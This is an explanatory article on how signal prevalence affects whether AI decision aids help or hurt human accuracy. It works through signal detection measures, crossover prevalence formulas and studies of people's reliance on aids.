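# Signal prevalence and human-AI team performance: why base rates can reverse the benefit of AI assistance

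## Prevalence, errors and the measures of a decision maker

Many decisions involve sorting cases into two kinds, such as mammograms with and without cancer, or faces that do and do not match a passport photograph. A case is positive if it contains what the decision maker is looking for, and the share of all cases that are positive is the prevalence, or base rate. Prevalence can determine whether an AI aid helps. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe's team, describes laboratory experiments in which people did better with a simulated AI aid than without it when 50% of the cases were positive, but significantly worse with it when 10% were. The aid was equally good at telling the two kinds of case apart in both conditions.

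### The four outcomes

Suppose a person calls each of 1,000 cases positive or negative, and half of the cases are actually positive. Each call falls into one of four cells.

| | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 400 hits | 100 misses | 500 |
| Negative cases | 50 false alarms | 450 correct rejections | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the person calls positive (400 of 500, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the person calls positive (50 of 500, or 10%). Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate (90%). Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct (850 of 1,000, or 85%). Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive calls that are correct (400 of 450, or 89%).

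The hit rate and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 400 hits as their numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true state of a case, which nobody knows when making the decision. PPV is the share of positive calls that are correct, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

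Now keep the hit rate at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, and let positive cases become rarer.

| Prevalence | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 47.1% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 891 | 7.5% | 89.9% |

The person's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in every row. PPV falls sharply because there are fewer positive cases to find and more negative ones to get wrong. A positive call multiplies the odds that a case is positive by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 8. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, but starting odds of 1 to 99 become only 8 to 99, so the call is still probably wrong. Accuracy rises slightly as prevalence falls, because it depends more on the negative cases, of which the person gets 90% right.

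Real screening falls near the bottom of that table or below it. The reader study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used an enriched test set, which has far more cancers than ordinary practice would supply. When the researchers recalculated the results for a prevalence of 0.6%, double reading with a radiologist as first reader had a hit rate of about 91%, but it led to 168 recalls per 1,000 women, and only 3.0% of the recalled women would have had cancer.

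### Ability and caution

A decision maker's hit and false-alarm rates depend both on how well the person can tell cases apart and on how readily the person calls a case positive. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an early example from radiology. In 1949, the radiologist L. H. Garland noted that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that it came partly from differences in how readily radiologists reported disease.

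Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person can tell positive cases from negative ones and how readily they call a case positive. In its standard form, each case gives the person some amount of evidence, x. The values of x for positive and negative cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the positive curve further to the right because positive cases give more evidence on average. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the cases apart. The person calls a case positive when x exceeds a cut-off called the criterion, c. With zero placed midway between the peaks, a positive c is conservative (the person needs more evidence to call a case positive) and a negative c is liberal.

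The hit rate is then the part of the right-hand curve that lies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the left-hand curve that does. In the form that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives for a memory task:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, which gives a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. Raising c lowers both rates, so getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires a larger d′.

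The equations can also be solved for d′ and c. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The person in the tables, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, and so is slightly conservative.

### Where the cut-off should be

How much evidence should a person require? If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the person should call a case positive whenever a positive case is the likelier source of the evidence, taking prevalence into account. With p for prevalence, that means whenever the height of the positive curve at x, divided by the height of the negative curve, exceeds (1 − p)/p. For two bell curves of equal width the ratio of heights works out at e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms gives the accuracy-maximising criterion:

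c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

(Landy (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule but measures the cut-off from the peak of the negative curve, which adds d′/2.)

For a d′ of 2.12, the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy is 0 at 50% prevalence, 1.03 at 10% and 2.16 at 1%. At 10% prevalence, a person using this cut-off finds only 51 of the 100 positive cases in every 1,000. At 1%, the person finds between one and two of the 10 positive cases and reaches an accuracy of 99.07%, compared with 99% for calling every case negative. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tendency to miss a larger share of positive cases when they are rare. Part of that tendency is what a person who cared only about accuracy should do.

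Few people looking for tumours care only about accuracy. The rule extends to unequal costs by adding a term:

c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]) / d′

Each cost is the difference in value between the right and wrong answers for that kind of case. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, then at 10% prevalence the two terms cancel and the best cut-off returns to 0. This nine-to-one ratio also arises in practice. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, where the commonly recommended rule is to choose advanced surgery once that probability reaches 10%. Following that rule means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

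People do not follow the formula closely. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, note that healthy observers commonly set a cut-off between the neutral one and the best one. They reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone earned four times as much as recognising a low one. The best cut-off was −0.4, and participants without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged −0.13. Landy adds that the effects of prevalence and payoff do not simply sum in human behaviour, as they do in the formula.

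An aid's output changes the probability that a case is positive. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) describe the ideal response as replacing p with this updated probability. For an aid with the same 80% and 10% rates, at 10% prevalence, the probability of a positive case is 47% after an alarm (the aid's PPV) and 2.4% after silence. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's, a person with a d′ of 2.12 who wants to be right as often as possible should use a cut-off of 0.06 after an alarm and 1.74 after silence, instead of 1.03 for every case. This adjustment is difficult for someone who may know neither the prevalence nor the aid's error rates.

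This analysis assumes bell curves of equal width, which looks false for many search tasks. Researchers can check the assumption by varying the cut-off and plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1. Wolfe's team reports that search experiments typically give a slope of around 0.6, which means that evidence from positive cases varies more than evidence from negative ones. The standard formula for d′ then gives a value that changes with the cut-off. At a slope of 0.6, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation of the negative curve raises the calculated d′ by 0.4, even though the person is no better at telling positive cases from negative ones. Since low prevalence leads people to raise their cut-offs, researchers could mistake this shift for an improvement in skill. The team expected a slope of 1 for its own colour-judging task,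 and planned an experiment at four prevalences partly to check this.

### Why the measures disagree about an aid

This example uses the person from the tables again, at 10% prevalence, with two invented aids. Aid A only makes the person more cautious, moving the cut-off from 0.22 to 1.03. Aid B improves discrimination but also makes the person more willing to call a case positive, so the hit rate rises to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 15%. The cost column counts nine points for each miss and one for each false alarm.

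| 1,000 cases, 100 positive | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | PPV | d′ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | 47% | 2.1 | 270 |
| Person with aid A | 51 | 49 | 16 | 93.5% | 76% | 2.1 | 457 |
| Person with aid B | 95 | 5 | 135 | 86.0% | 41% | 2.7 | 180 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | undefined | undefined | 900 |

Whether each aid helped depends on the measure. With aid A, accuracy and PPV rose, d′ did not change, and the cost increased by more than two thirds. With aid B, accuracy and PPV fell, but d′ and the cost both improved.

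All of these figures are correct. Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so with nine negative cases for every positive one it mostly reflects the false-alarm rate. PPV excludes misses, and a person can raise it by calling only the most obvious cases positive. d′ measures discrimination, not whether the cut-off suits the task. The cost figure shows which aid is better in practice, but only for someone who accepts the nine-to-one cost ratio. At a ratio of one to one, cost and accuracy give the same ranking, and aid A ranks first.

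The bottom row of the table shows why accuracy in particular can mislead. At 10% prevalence, answering "no" to every case is 90% accurate, which beats both the unaided person and the person with aid B, even though it finds no signals. Van Calster and colleagues similarly note that the further prevalence is from one half, the easier it is to beat a predictive model's accuracy by putting every case in the more common class.

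They instead recommend a measure that weights errors by their harm, such as net benefit, which is the number of hits per case examined minus the number of false alarms per case, weighted by their relative harm. By that measure, the person scores 0.070 alone, 0.049 with aid A and 0.080 with aid B, while always answering "no" scores zero. In the ovarian study, with 434 malignant tumours among 894 women, the 10% rule produced 414 hits, 20 misses and 164 false alarms. Accuracy was only 79%, but net benefit was 0.44, higher than for performing extensive surgery on everyone or on no one, because the rule deliberately accepts more false alarms to find more cancers.

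Low prevalence also makes some of these measures hard to estimate. In a block of 200 trials at 10% prevalence, the length Wolfe's team used, only 20 cases are positive, so one extra hit raises the hit rate by five percentage points. A participant who finds all 20 has an infinite d′ by the formula. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, turning 20 out of 20 into 97.6%. This keeps d′ finite, but the estimate still rests on only 20 positive cases.

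### Better than whom?

A claim that the aid helped also needs a point of comparison. A human-AI team can do better than the person alone, better than the AI alone, or better than the stronger of the two. Researchers often call the first result augmentation and the last one synergy.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and the team on three tasks, two of them judgements of sentiment and the other a set of questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On one task people alone were 87.7% accurate, the AI 84.0% and the team 91.2%. On another, people alone were 81.5% accurate, the AI 84.0% and the team 88.9%. The team also did better than both members on the remaining task, but its advantage over the better member generalised only on the sentiment tasks. Teams gained between 6.3 and 24.7 percentage points over unaided people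 on items that the AI got right, and fell below unaided people on all 23 items that it got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of items the AI gets right and wrong, even when people's responses to good and bad advice stay the same.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that human-AI teams outperformed unaided people by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. The 171 comparisons where experimenters also tested the AI alone showed no synergy overall, as teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Their 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. Results varied widely between studies, and the pooled outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as correct decisions, so the averages are a poor guide to any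 particular detection task.

Prevalence can change which member of the team is more accurate. The simulated aid in Wolfe's experiments had a d′ of 2.2 and a conservative criterion of 0.5, which by the formulas above gives a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At 50% prevalence, the aid alone would be 83.5% accurate, slightly below the 85% of the person in the tables. At 10%, the aid would be 92.3% accurate and the person 89%, if neither moved their cut-off. A team that was 90% accurate at both prevalences would therefore be more accurate than either member at 50% prevalence, but less accurate than the aid alone at 10%.

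## A calculation in which the same aid helps at one prevalence and hurts at another

An aid that changes a person's decisions usually changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Let H and F be those rates without the aid, ΔH and ΔF the amounts by which the aid changes them, and p the prevalence. Accuracy adds the positive cases that the person gets right to the negative ones:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

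Subtracting accuracy without the aid from accuracy with it leaves

change in accuracy = pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF

Here pΔH is the number of extra hits per case, and (1 − p)ΔF is the number of extra false alarms per case. At 50% prevalence, a one-point change in either rate changes accuracy by the same amount. At 10%, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate lowers accuracy nine times as much as a one-point rise in the hit rate raises it.

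The aid makes no difference when the two terms are equal. Solving for p gives the crossover prevalence, where the aid changes from helping to hurting:

crossover prevalence = ΔF / (ΔF + ΔH)

Aid B in the previous section raised the hit rate by 15 points and the false-alarm rate by 5, so its crossover is 5/20, or 25%. It lowered accuracy at 10% prevalence because 10% is below that crossover. Any aid that raises both rates helps above its crossover and hurts below it, while an aid that lowers both rates does the opposite. An aid that raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate helps at every prevalence, so the formula gives no value between 0 and 1.

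### Psychological tests and base rates

This reasoning goes back to clinical psychology in the 1950s, when psychologists were using questionnaires and other tests to help classify patients. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked when such a test is worth giving. Their standard was that it should produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate and putting every patient in the more common class. They complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge by this standard because base rates were "virtually never reported".

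*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) illustrates the point with published results for the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a scale that psychologists use to spot exaggerated symptoms. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning everyone to the more common class.

| Prevalence | Cut-off score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy of test | Accuracy without test |
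|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 100% | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| 45% | 100 | 97% | 20% | 88% | 55% |
| 16% | 90 | 100% | 32% | 74% | 84% |
| 16% | 100 | 100% | 19% | 84% | 84% |

With a cut-off of 90, the test has the same hit and false-alarm rates in both groups, but it is much more accurate than always answering "no" at 45% prevalence and ten points less accurate at 16%. Always answering "no" gives hit and false-alarm rates of zero, so ΔH and ΔF in the crossover formula are the test's own rates. The crossover is therefore 32/132, or 24%, which lies between the two groups' prevalences. Raising the cut-off to 100 lowers the crossover in the low-prevalence group to 19/119, or 16%. This equals the group's prevalence, so the test is only as accurate as always answering "no".

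### An aid that catches missed cases

Meehl and Rosen compared using a test with not using one. An AI aid is usually used by a person who can already do the task fairly well, so the calculation needs a rule for combining the person's answers with the AI's.

Suppose the person has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0), which gives a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%. The aid has a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, the settings of the simulated aid in Wolfe's experiments, so its hit rate is 72.6% and its false-alarm rate is 5.5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is just as likely to find a positive case that the person missed as one that the person found, and its false alarms are unrelated to the person's.

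Under an "either" rule, the team calls a case positive if the person or the aid does. It misses a positive case only when both miss it, which happens 15.9% × 27.4% = 4.4% of the time, so the team's hit rate is 95.6%. It correctly rejects a negative case only when both reject it, which happens 84.1% × 94.5% = 79.5% of the time, so its false-alarm rate is 20.5%. The table also includes a "both" rule, under which the team calls a case positive only if both the person and the aid do.

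| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Aid alone | 72.6% | 5.5% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| "Either" rule | 95.6% | 20.5% | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| "Both" rule | 61.1% | 0.9% | 80.1% | 95.3% |

The "either" rule raises accuracy by 3.5 points at 50% prevalence and lowers it by 3.0 points at 10%. It adds 11.5 points to the hit rate and 4.6 to the false-alarm rate at both prevalences. In 1,000 cases at 50% prevalence, the rule produces an average of 57.6 extra hits and 23.1 extra false alarms, or about 35 more correct decisions. At 10%, it produces 11.5 extra hits and 41.5 extra false alarms, or 30 fewer correct decisions. The gains and losses are equal at a prevalence of 4.6/16.1, or about 29%.

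Under the "either" rule, the aid can change the team's answer only on cases the person has called negative, and its alarms on those cases improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. At 50% prevalence, the person calls 500 of every 1,000 cases negative, and 79 of those are actually positive. The aid's alarms on these 500 cases are right 71% of the time, so they raise the team's accuracy. At 10% prevalence, the person calls 773 cases negative, and only 16 of those are positive. The aid's alarms are then right just 22% of the time, so they lower the team's accuracy.

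The aid's overall PPV would not reveal this. At 10% prevalence, 60% of its alarms across all 1,000 cases are correct, but many of those correct alarms are for cases the person has already found, so they add nothing.

### An aid that removes false alarms

With the same person and aid, the "both" rule produces the opposite pattern. The team's hit rate is 84.1% × 72.6% = 61.1%, and its false-alarm rate is 15.9% × 5.5% = 0.9%. Compared with the person alone, the hit rate falls by 23.1 points and the false-alarm rate by 15.0. The aid therefore helps when prevalence is below 15.0/(15.0 + 23.1), or about 39%, and hurts when it is higher.

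In 1,000 cases at 50% prevalence, the team makes 115 fewer hits and 75 fewer false alarms than the person alone, so accuracy falls to 80.1%. At 10% prevalence, it makes 23 fewer hits and 135 fewer false alarms, so accuracy rises to 95.3%. Between 29% and 39% prevalence, both rules are more accurate than the person alone.

So low prevalence does not by itself make an aid harmful. As positive cases become rarer, there are fewer misses for an aid to catch and more false alarms for it to remove. Predicting whether an aid will raise or lower accuracy therefore requires knowing which of the person's answers it can change, as well as its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

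Under either rule, the team is better at telling positive cases from negative ones than the person or the aid alone. The standard formulas give a d′ of 2.5 for the "either" team and 2.7 for the "both" team. The rules differ mainly in where they put the team's cut-off. The "either" team has a liberal criterion of −0.44, and the "both" team has a conservative criterion of 1.05. For a team with a d′ of 2.5, the most accurate criterion is 0 at 50% prevalence and 0.87 at 10%. The "either" team's criterion is fairly close to the best one at 50%, but at 10% it is so far off that the team loses more accuracy than it gains from better discrimination.

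### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, each extra hit is worth k avoided false alarms, and the formula becomes

crossover prevalence = ΔF / (ΔF + kΔH)

With the nine-to-one ratio from the previous section, a miss counts nine penalty points and a false alarm counts one. The crossover then falls from 29% to 4.3% for the "either" rule and from 39% to 6.7% for the "both" rule, so at 10% prevalence the "either" rule now helps and the "both" rule hurts. At that prevalence, the person alone gets 286 penalty points per 1,000 cases, compared with 223 under the "either" rule and 358 under the "both" rule.

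At low prevalence, the "either" rule can raise the cost even when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. At 1%, it raises the cost from 171 to 207 when a miss costs nine times as much. At 0.6%, the prevalence in the breast screening calculation described earlier, a miss would have to cost about 66 times as much as a false alarm before the rule lowered the cost.

The choice of cost ratio can therefore determine the result, and a particular ratio is often hard to defend. Vrieze gives an example with invented costs, in which a clinician must decide whether to hospitalise a patient who has a 1% risk of suicide. If a death costs 225 and an unnecessary stay costs 100, the expected cost is 2.25 without hospitalisation and 99 with it. If the costs are 1,000 and 1, the expected costs are 10 and 0.99, and hospitalisation is the better choice. Vrieze then asks whose costs should count and how anyone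 would measure them.

### Moving the cut-offs

One objection to the worked example is that the aid may hurt only because the person has not adjusted their criterion to the low prevalence. At 10% prevalence, a person who keeps a neutral criterion is 84.1% accurate, while someone who answers "no" to every case is 90% accurate.

At 10% prevalence, the person is most accurate with a criterion of ln(9)/2, or 1.10. Moving to this criterion lowers the hit rate to 46.1% and the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. The table shows the results of the "either" rule when the person uses this criterion, first with the original aid and then with the same aid at a more conservative cut-off.

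| 1,000 cases, 100 positive | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, c = 1.10 | 46.1 | 16.1 | 93.0% |
| With aid at c = 0.5 | 85.2 | 64.6 | 92.1% |
| With aid at c = 1.0 | 75.2 | 31.9 | 94.3% |

At 10% prevalence, the original aid still lowers accuracy, but by less than one percentage point. A cautious person misses more positive cases, which leaves more for the aid to find, so the prevalence above which the aid helps drops from 29% to 12%.

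Raising the aid's cut-off to 1.0 restores the benefit. The aid's hit rate falls from 72.6% to 54.0% and its false-alarm rate from 5.5% to 1.8%, while its d′ stays at 2.2. The team makes 10 fewer hits and nearly 33 fewer false alarms than at the lower cut-off, and is now 1.3 points more accurate than the person alone. Team accuracy is highest, at 94.5%, when the aid's cut-off is about 1.27.

These settings suit only this person, at this prevalence. If the person still had a neutral criterion, the aid at c = 1.0 would lower accuracy at 10% prevalence from 84.1% to 83.6%. The aid would need a cut-off of about 1.26 to leave accuracy unchanged, and no cut-off would raise it by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. For the cautious person, the aid at c = 1.0 hurts below a crossover prevalence of 5.7%, so it would hurt again if prevalence fell to 1% and nobody moved a cut-off. A developer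 who sets an aid's cut-off by testing the aid alone cannot know which side of the crossover its users will be on.

### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The crossover formula works for any values of ΔH and ΔF, but the values in the worked example depend on stronger assumptions: bell curves of equal width, rates that stay the same when prevalence changes, a team that applies its rule mechanically, and independent errors. People tend to become more conservative when positive cases are rare, so researchers need to measure ΔH and ΔF at the prevalence that matters to them.

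The person's and the aid's errors are also unlikely to be independent. A faint tumour that is hard for a radiologist to see may also be hard for an AI system to detect. Under the "either" rule, this overlap shrinks ΔH because the aid finds fewer of the cases that the person missed. If the person and the aid also tend to give false alarms on the same negative cases, ΔF shrinks as well. If the aid gives alarms only on cases that the person has already called positive, it doesn't change any of the team's decisions.

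The effect of overlap on the crossover depends on whether it occurs on positive cases, negative cases, or both. Vrieze notes that the correlation between two tests can differ between people who have a condition and people who do not. If overlap on positive cases halves ΔH in the original example while false alarms remain independent, the crossover rises from 29% to 44%, and the aid hurts at 35% prevalence instead of helping. If overlap halves ΔF but not ΔH, the crossover falls to 17%. If it halves both, the crossover stays at 29% and the gains and losses are half as large.

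### The most that a person could gain

Both rules are crude ways to use an aid. Under the "either" rule, the team accepts every alarm, however clearly negative the case looks to the person, and under the "both" rule it ignores even the strongest evidence when the aid is silent. Douer and Meyer describe a better approach, covered in the previous section, in which the person still weighs the evidence but requires less of it after an alarm and more after silence.

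For the person and aid in the example, with independent errors, the most accurate cut-offs at 50% prevalence are −1.29 after an alarm and 0.62 after silence. They give an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 84.1% for the person alone. At 10% prevalence the cut-offs are −0.19 and 1.72, and accuracy is 95.7%, compared with 93.0% for a person without an aid who uses the best cut-off for that prevalence. Someone who used the aid this way would be more accurate with it than without it at both prevalences. The gap between the two cut-offs is 1.91 at both prevalences, and both cut-offs are 1.10 higher at 10% prevalence than at 50%.

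Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that such a person could gain from an aid that gives only a yes or no. For each possible aid cut-off, they found the person's best pair of cut-offs, worked out the team's hit and false-alarm rates, and converted these into a team d′. They then chose the aid cut-off that gave the highest team d′.

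The gains are modest, and they are largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid reported its full evidence instead of a yes or no, the limit would be √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. Adding an aid with a d′ of 0.5 to a person with a d′ of 1 raises the team's d′ only to about 1.08. When the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the team reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

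Meyer and Kuchar also give an approximation for the team's highest possible d′:

team d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

where d′ₕ belongs to the human and d′ₐ to the aid. For the pair in the worked example, it gives 2.74. The approximation breaks down for very weak aids. If the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula puts the team below the person alone, which cannot be the best possible result because the person could ignore the aid. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the aid have unrelated information, and they note that their estimates are probably too high for that reason.

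Meyer and Kuchar then examined cases where the person gives the aid the wrong weight. They measured trust as the gap between the person's two cut-offs divided by the optimal gap. At a ratio of 1, the team does as well as it can. As the ratio falls towards zero, the person ignores the aid and the team's d′ approaches the person's own. As the ratio becomes very large, the person copies the aid and the team's d′ approaches the aid's. Trusting a weak aid too much can therefore make the team worse than the person alone, and trusting a strong aid too little can make it worse than the aid alone. They found that a person and an aid of similar ability are not prone to this loss.

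The worked example shows a loss that their analysis does not measure. The person and the aid have similar abilities, with d′ values of 2 and 2.2, and the team's d′ under the "either" rule is higher than both. Accuracy still falls at 10% prevalence because it also depends on the position of the cut-off, which d′ does not reflect. An aid can harm a team by making it worse at telling cases apart, or by making it call too many or too few cases positive. Only the second harm depends on prevalence in this way.

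Considering advice can also make a person less accurate if they can't tell when the advice is good. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a user who is right 60% of the time alone and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the aid's recommendations, regardless of whether they are correct. After rejecting one, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than the accuracy of either the user or the aid alone.

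If the user accepts 70% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 66%. This is better than working alone but worse than accepting every recommendation. The result also depends on whether the user knows things that the aid does not. Lehner and colleagues consider a user who can solve only problems that the aid also solves. Even if rejecting advice took no time, this user would be right 67% of the time, because rejecting a correct recommendation risks an error and rejecting a wrong one never leads to a correct answer.

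## Why extra information can make a person's decisions worse

The user that Lehner and colleagues imagined became less accurate by consulting a good aid. This is puzzling, because anyone can ignore advice. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would follow advice only when they expected it to improve a decision. Some of their decisions would still turn out worse, since even good advice is sometimes wrong, but free advice could never make their decisions worse on average.

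An aid can therefore do harm only if one of that argument's assumptions is false. A person may be unable to ignore the aid because they have to follow a fixed rule, such as accepting every alarm. Using the advice may also take time or attention, as it did for Lehner's user. Most research concerns a third possibility, that people weigh the advice wrongly.

The argument applies to whatever the person is trying to achieve, which may not be accuracy. Someone for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would be right to use aid B from the first section, even though it lowered accuracy.

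An ideal user would also never do worse than the AI alone, since they could copy its answers. Real teams often fall short of this ideal, as Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found, but its average covers so many different tasks that it can't be used to tell which mistakes were responsible.

### What the aid adds and what mistakes take away

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of an aid into two parts. The marginal value of the AI's information is what an ideal user would gain from it on top of what they already know. The behavioural penalty is how much worse the actual person does than that ideal user. The effect of the aid is the difference:

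improvement from the aid = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

Assistance hurts when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. Amin and colleagues prove the equation for scoring methods such as squared error. Under squared error, a person states the probability that a case is positive, and their loss is the squared difference between that probability and the true value, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one.

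Prevalence affects both terms. Suppose a person's own impression of a case and an aid's advice each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. The table gives the total squared error over 1,000 cases for three people who differ only in how they treat prevalence.

| How the person treats prevalence | 50% prevalence, alone | 50%, with aid | 10% prevalence, alone | 10%, with aid |
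|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 126.3 | 81.6 | 61.9 | 38.6 |
| Correctly alone, but as 50% when using the aid | 126.3 | 81.6 | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Always as 50% | 126.3 | 81.6 | 112.3 | 84.5 |

At 50% prevalence the three people do equally well, because treating prevalence as 50% is correct. At 10%, the marginal value of the aid's information falls from 44.7 to 23.3, since there is less uncertainty for it to remove. For the person in the middle row, the penalty rises from 0 to 45.9, so an aid that helped at 50% prevalence now does harm. Nearly all of the penalty comes from cases where the person and the aid disagree. When one says "yes" and the other says "no", the chance that the case is positive is 16%, but this person puts it at 64%.

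The person in the bottom row makes exactly the same mistakes with the aid, yet the aid helps because this person makes even larger mistakes alone, with a penalty of 50.4. Amin and colleagues' equation instead compares the assisted person with someone who makes no mistakes alone. An aid makes people's decisions worse only if it adds more to their mistakes than its information is worth. Evidence that people neglect prevalence is therefore not enough to show that an aid will harm them.

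Rarity can also make two sources of information more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a doctor and an AI system that each have a 70% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. A positive answer from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, positive answers from both raise the chance to 83.1%. A doctor who treats only patients who probably have the disease would therefore need both positive answers before treating anyone.

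### Adjusting too little to prevalence

In signal detection theory, β (beta) is the height of the positive curve divided by the height of the negative curve at a person's cut-off. For the highest accuracy, β should be 1 at 50% prevalence, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. People usually move β in the right direction but not far enough, as in the payoff experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalysed. This tendency, called "sluggish beta", is compatible with the low-prevalence effect, because people can miss a larger share of positive cases as those cases become rarer and still say "yes" too often for the best accuracy.

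Sluggish beta does not by itself explain why an aid would hurt accuracy. In the previous section's example, the person has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 2.2. If the person still uses the cut-offs that are best at 50% prevalence when prevalence is 10%, accuracy rises from 84.1% alone to 91.4% with the aid, whereas the "either" rule lowered it to 81.1%. A person who fails to adjust to low prevalence already has too many false alarms without the aid, but the aid causes a further loss only if its alarms have too much influence.

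Unlike sluggish beta, which concerns people's choices, base-rate neglect is an error in their beliefs. They give too little weight to prevalence when judging how likely a case is to be positive. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that even physicians sometimes mistake a test's hit rate for its PPV. The two tendencies can lead to the same choice. A radiologist who recalls a woman after an alarm may believe that the woman probably has cancer, or may know that the chance is low but still think it high enough to justify a recall. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask people to estimate probabilities as well as make decisions.

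An AI system's answers can also be biased when the prevalence in its training data differs from the prevalence where it is used. A system trained on few positive cases tends to favour the negative class. This bias works like a conservative criterion, so it can raise accuracy where positive cases are just as rare, but it causes extra misses where they are more common. Training data with too many positive cases have the opposite effect. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to a system with that opposite bias.

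Researchers asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom to diagnose 120 fictitious patients, each with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, from a list of ten symptoms. The instructions described the cold as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then change their answer. Half of the AI diagnoses came from a system trained on equal numbers of each disease. The other half came from a system trained on about 90% dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected the data during an outbreak. On the same test data, the balanced system was 81.9% accurate and the dengue-heavy one 73.2%. Participants did not see this difference, because the researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each system.

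When participants were wrong at first and the system was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced system and 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When they were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced system and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. Participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dengue-heavy system and then ignored most of its advice, even when it was correct.

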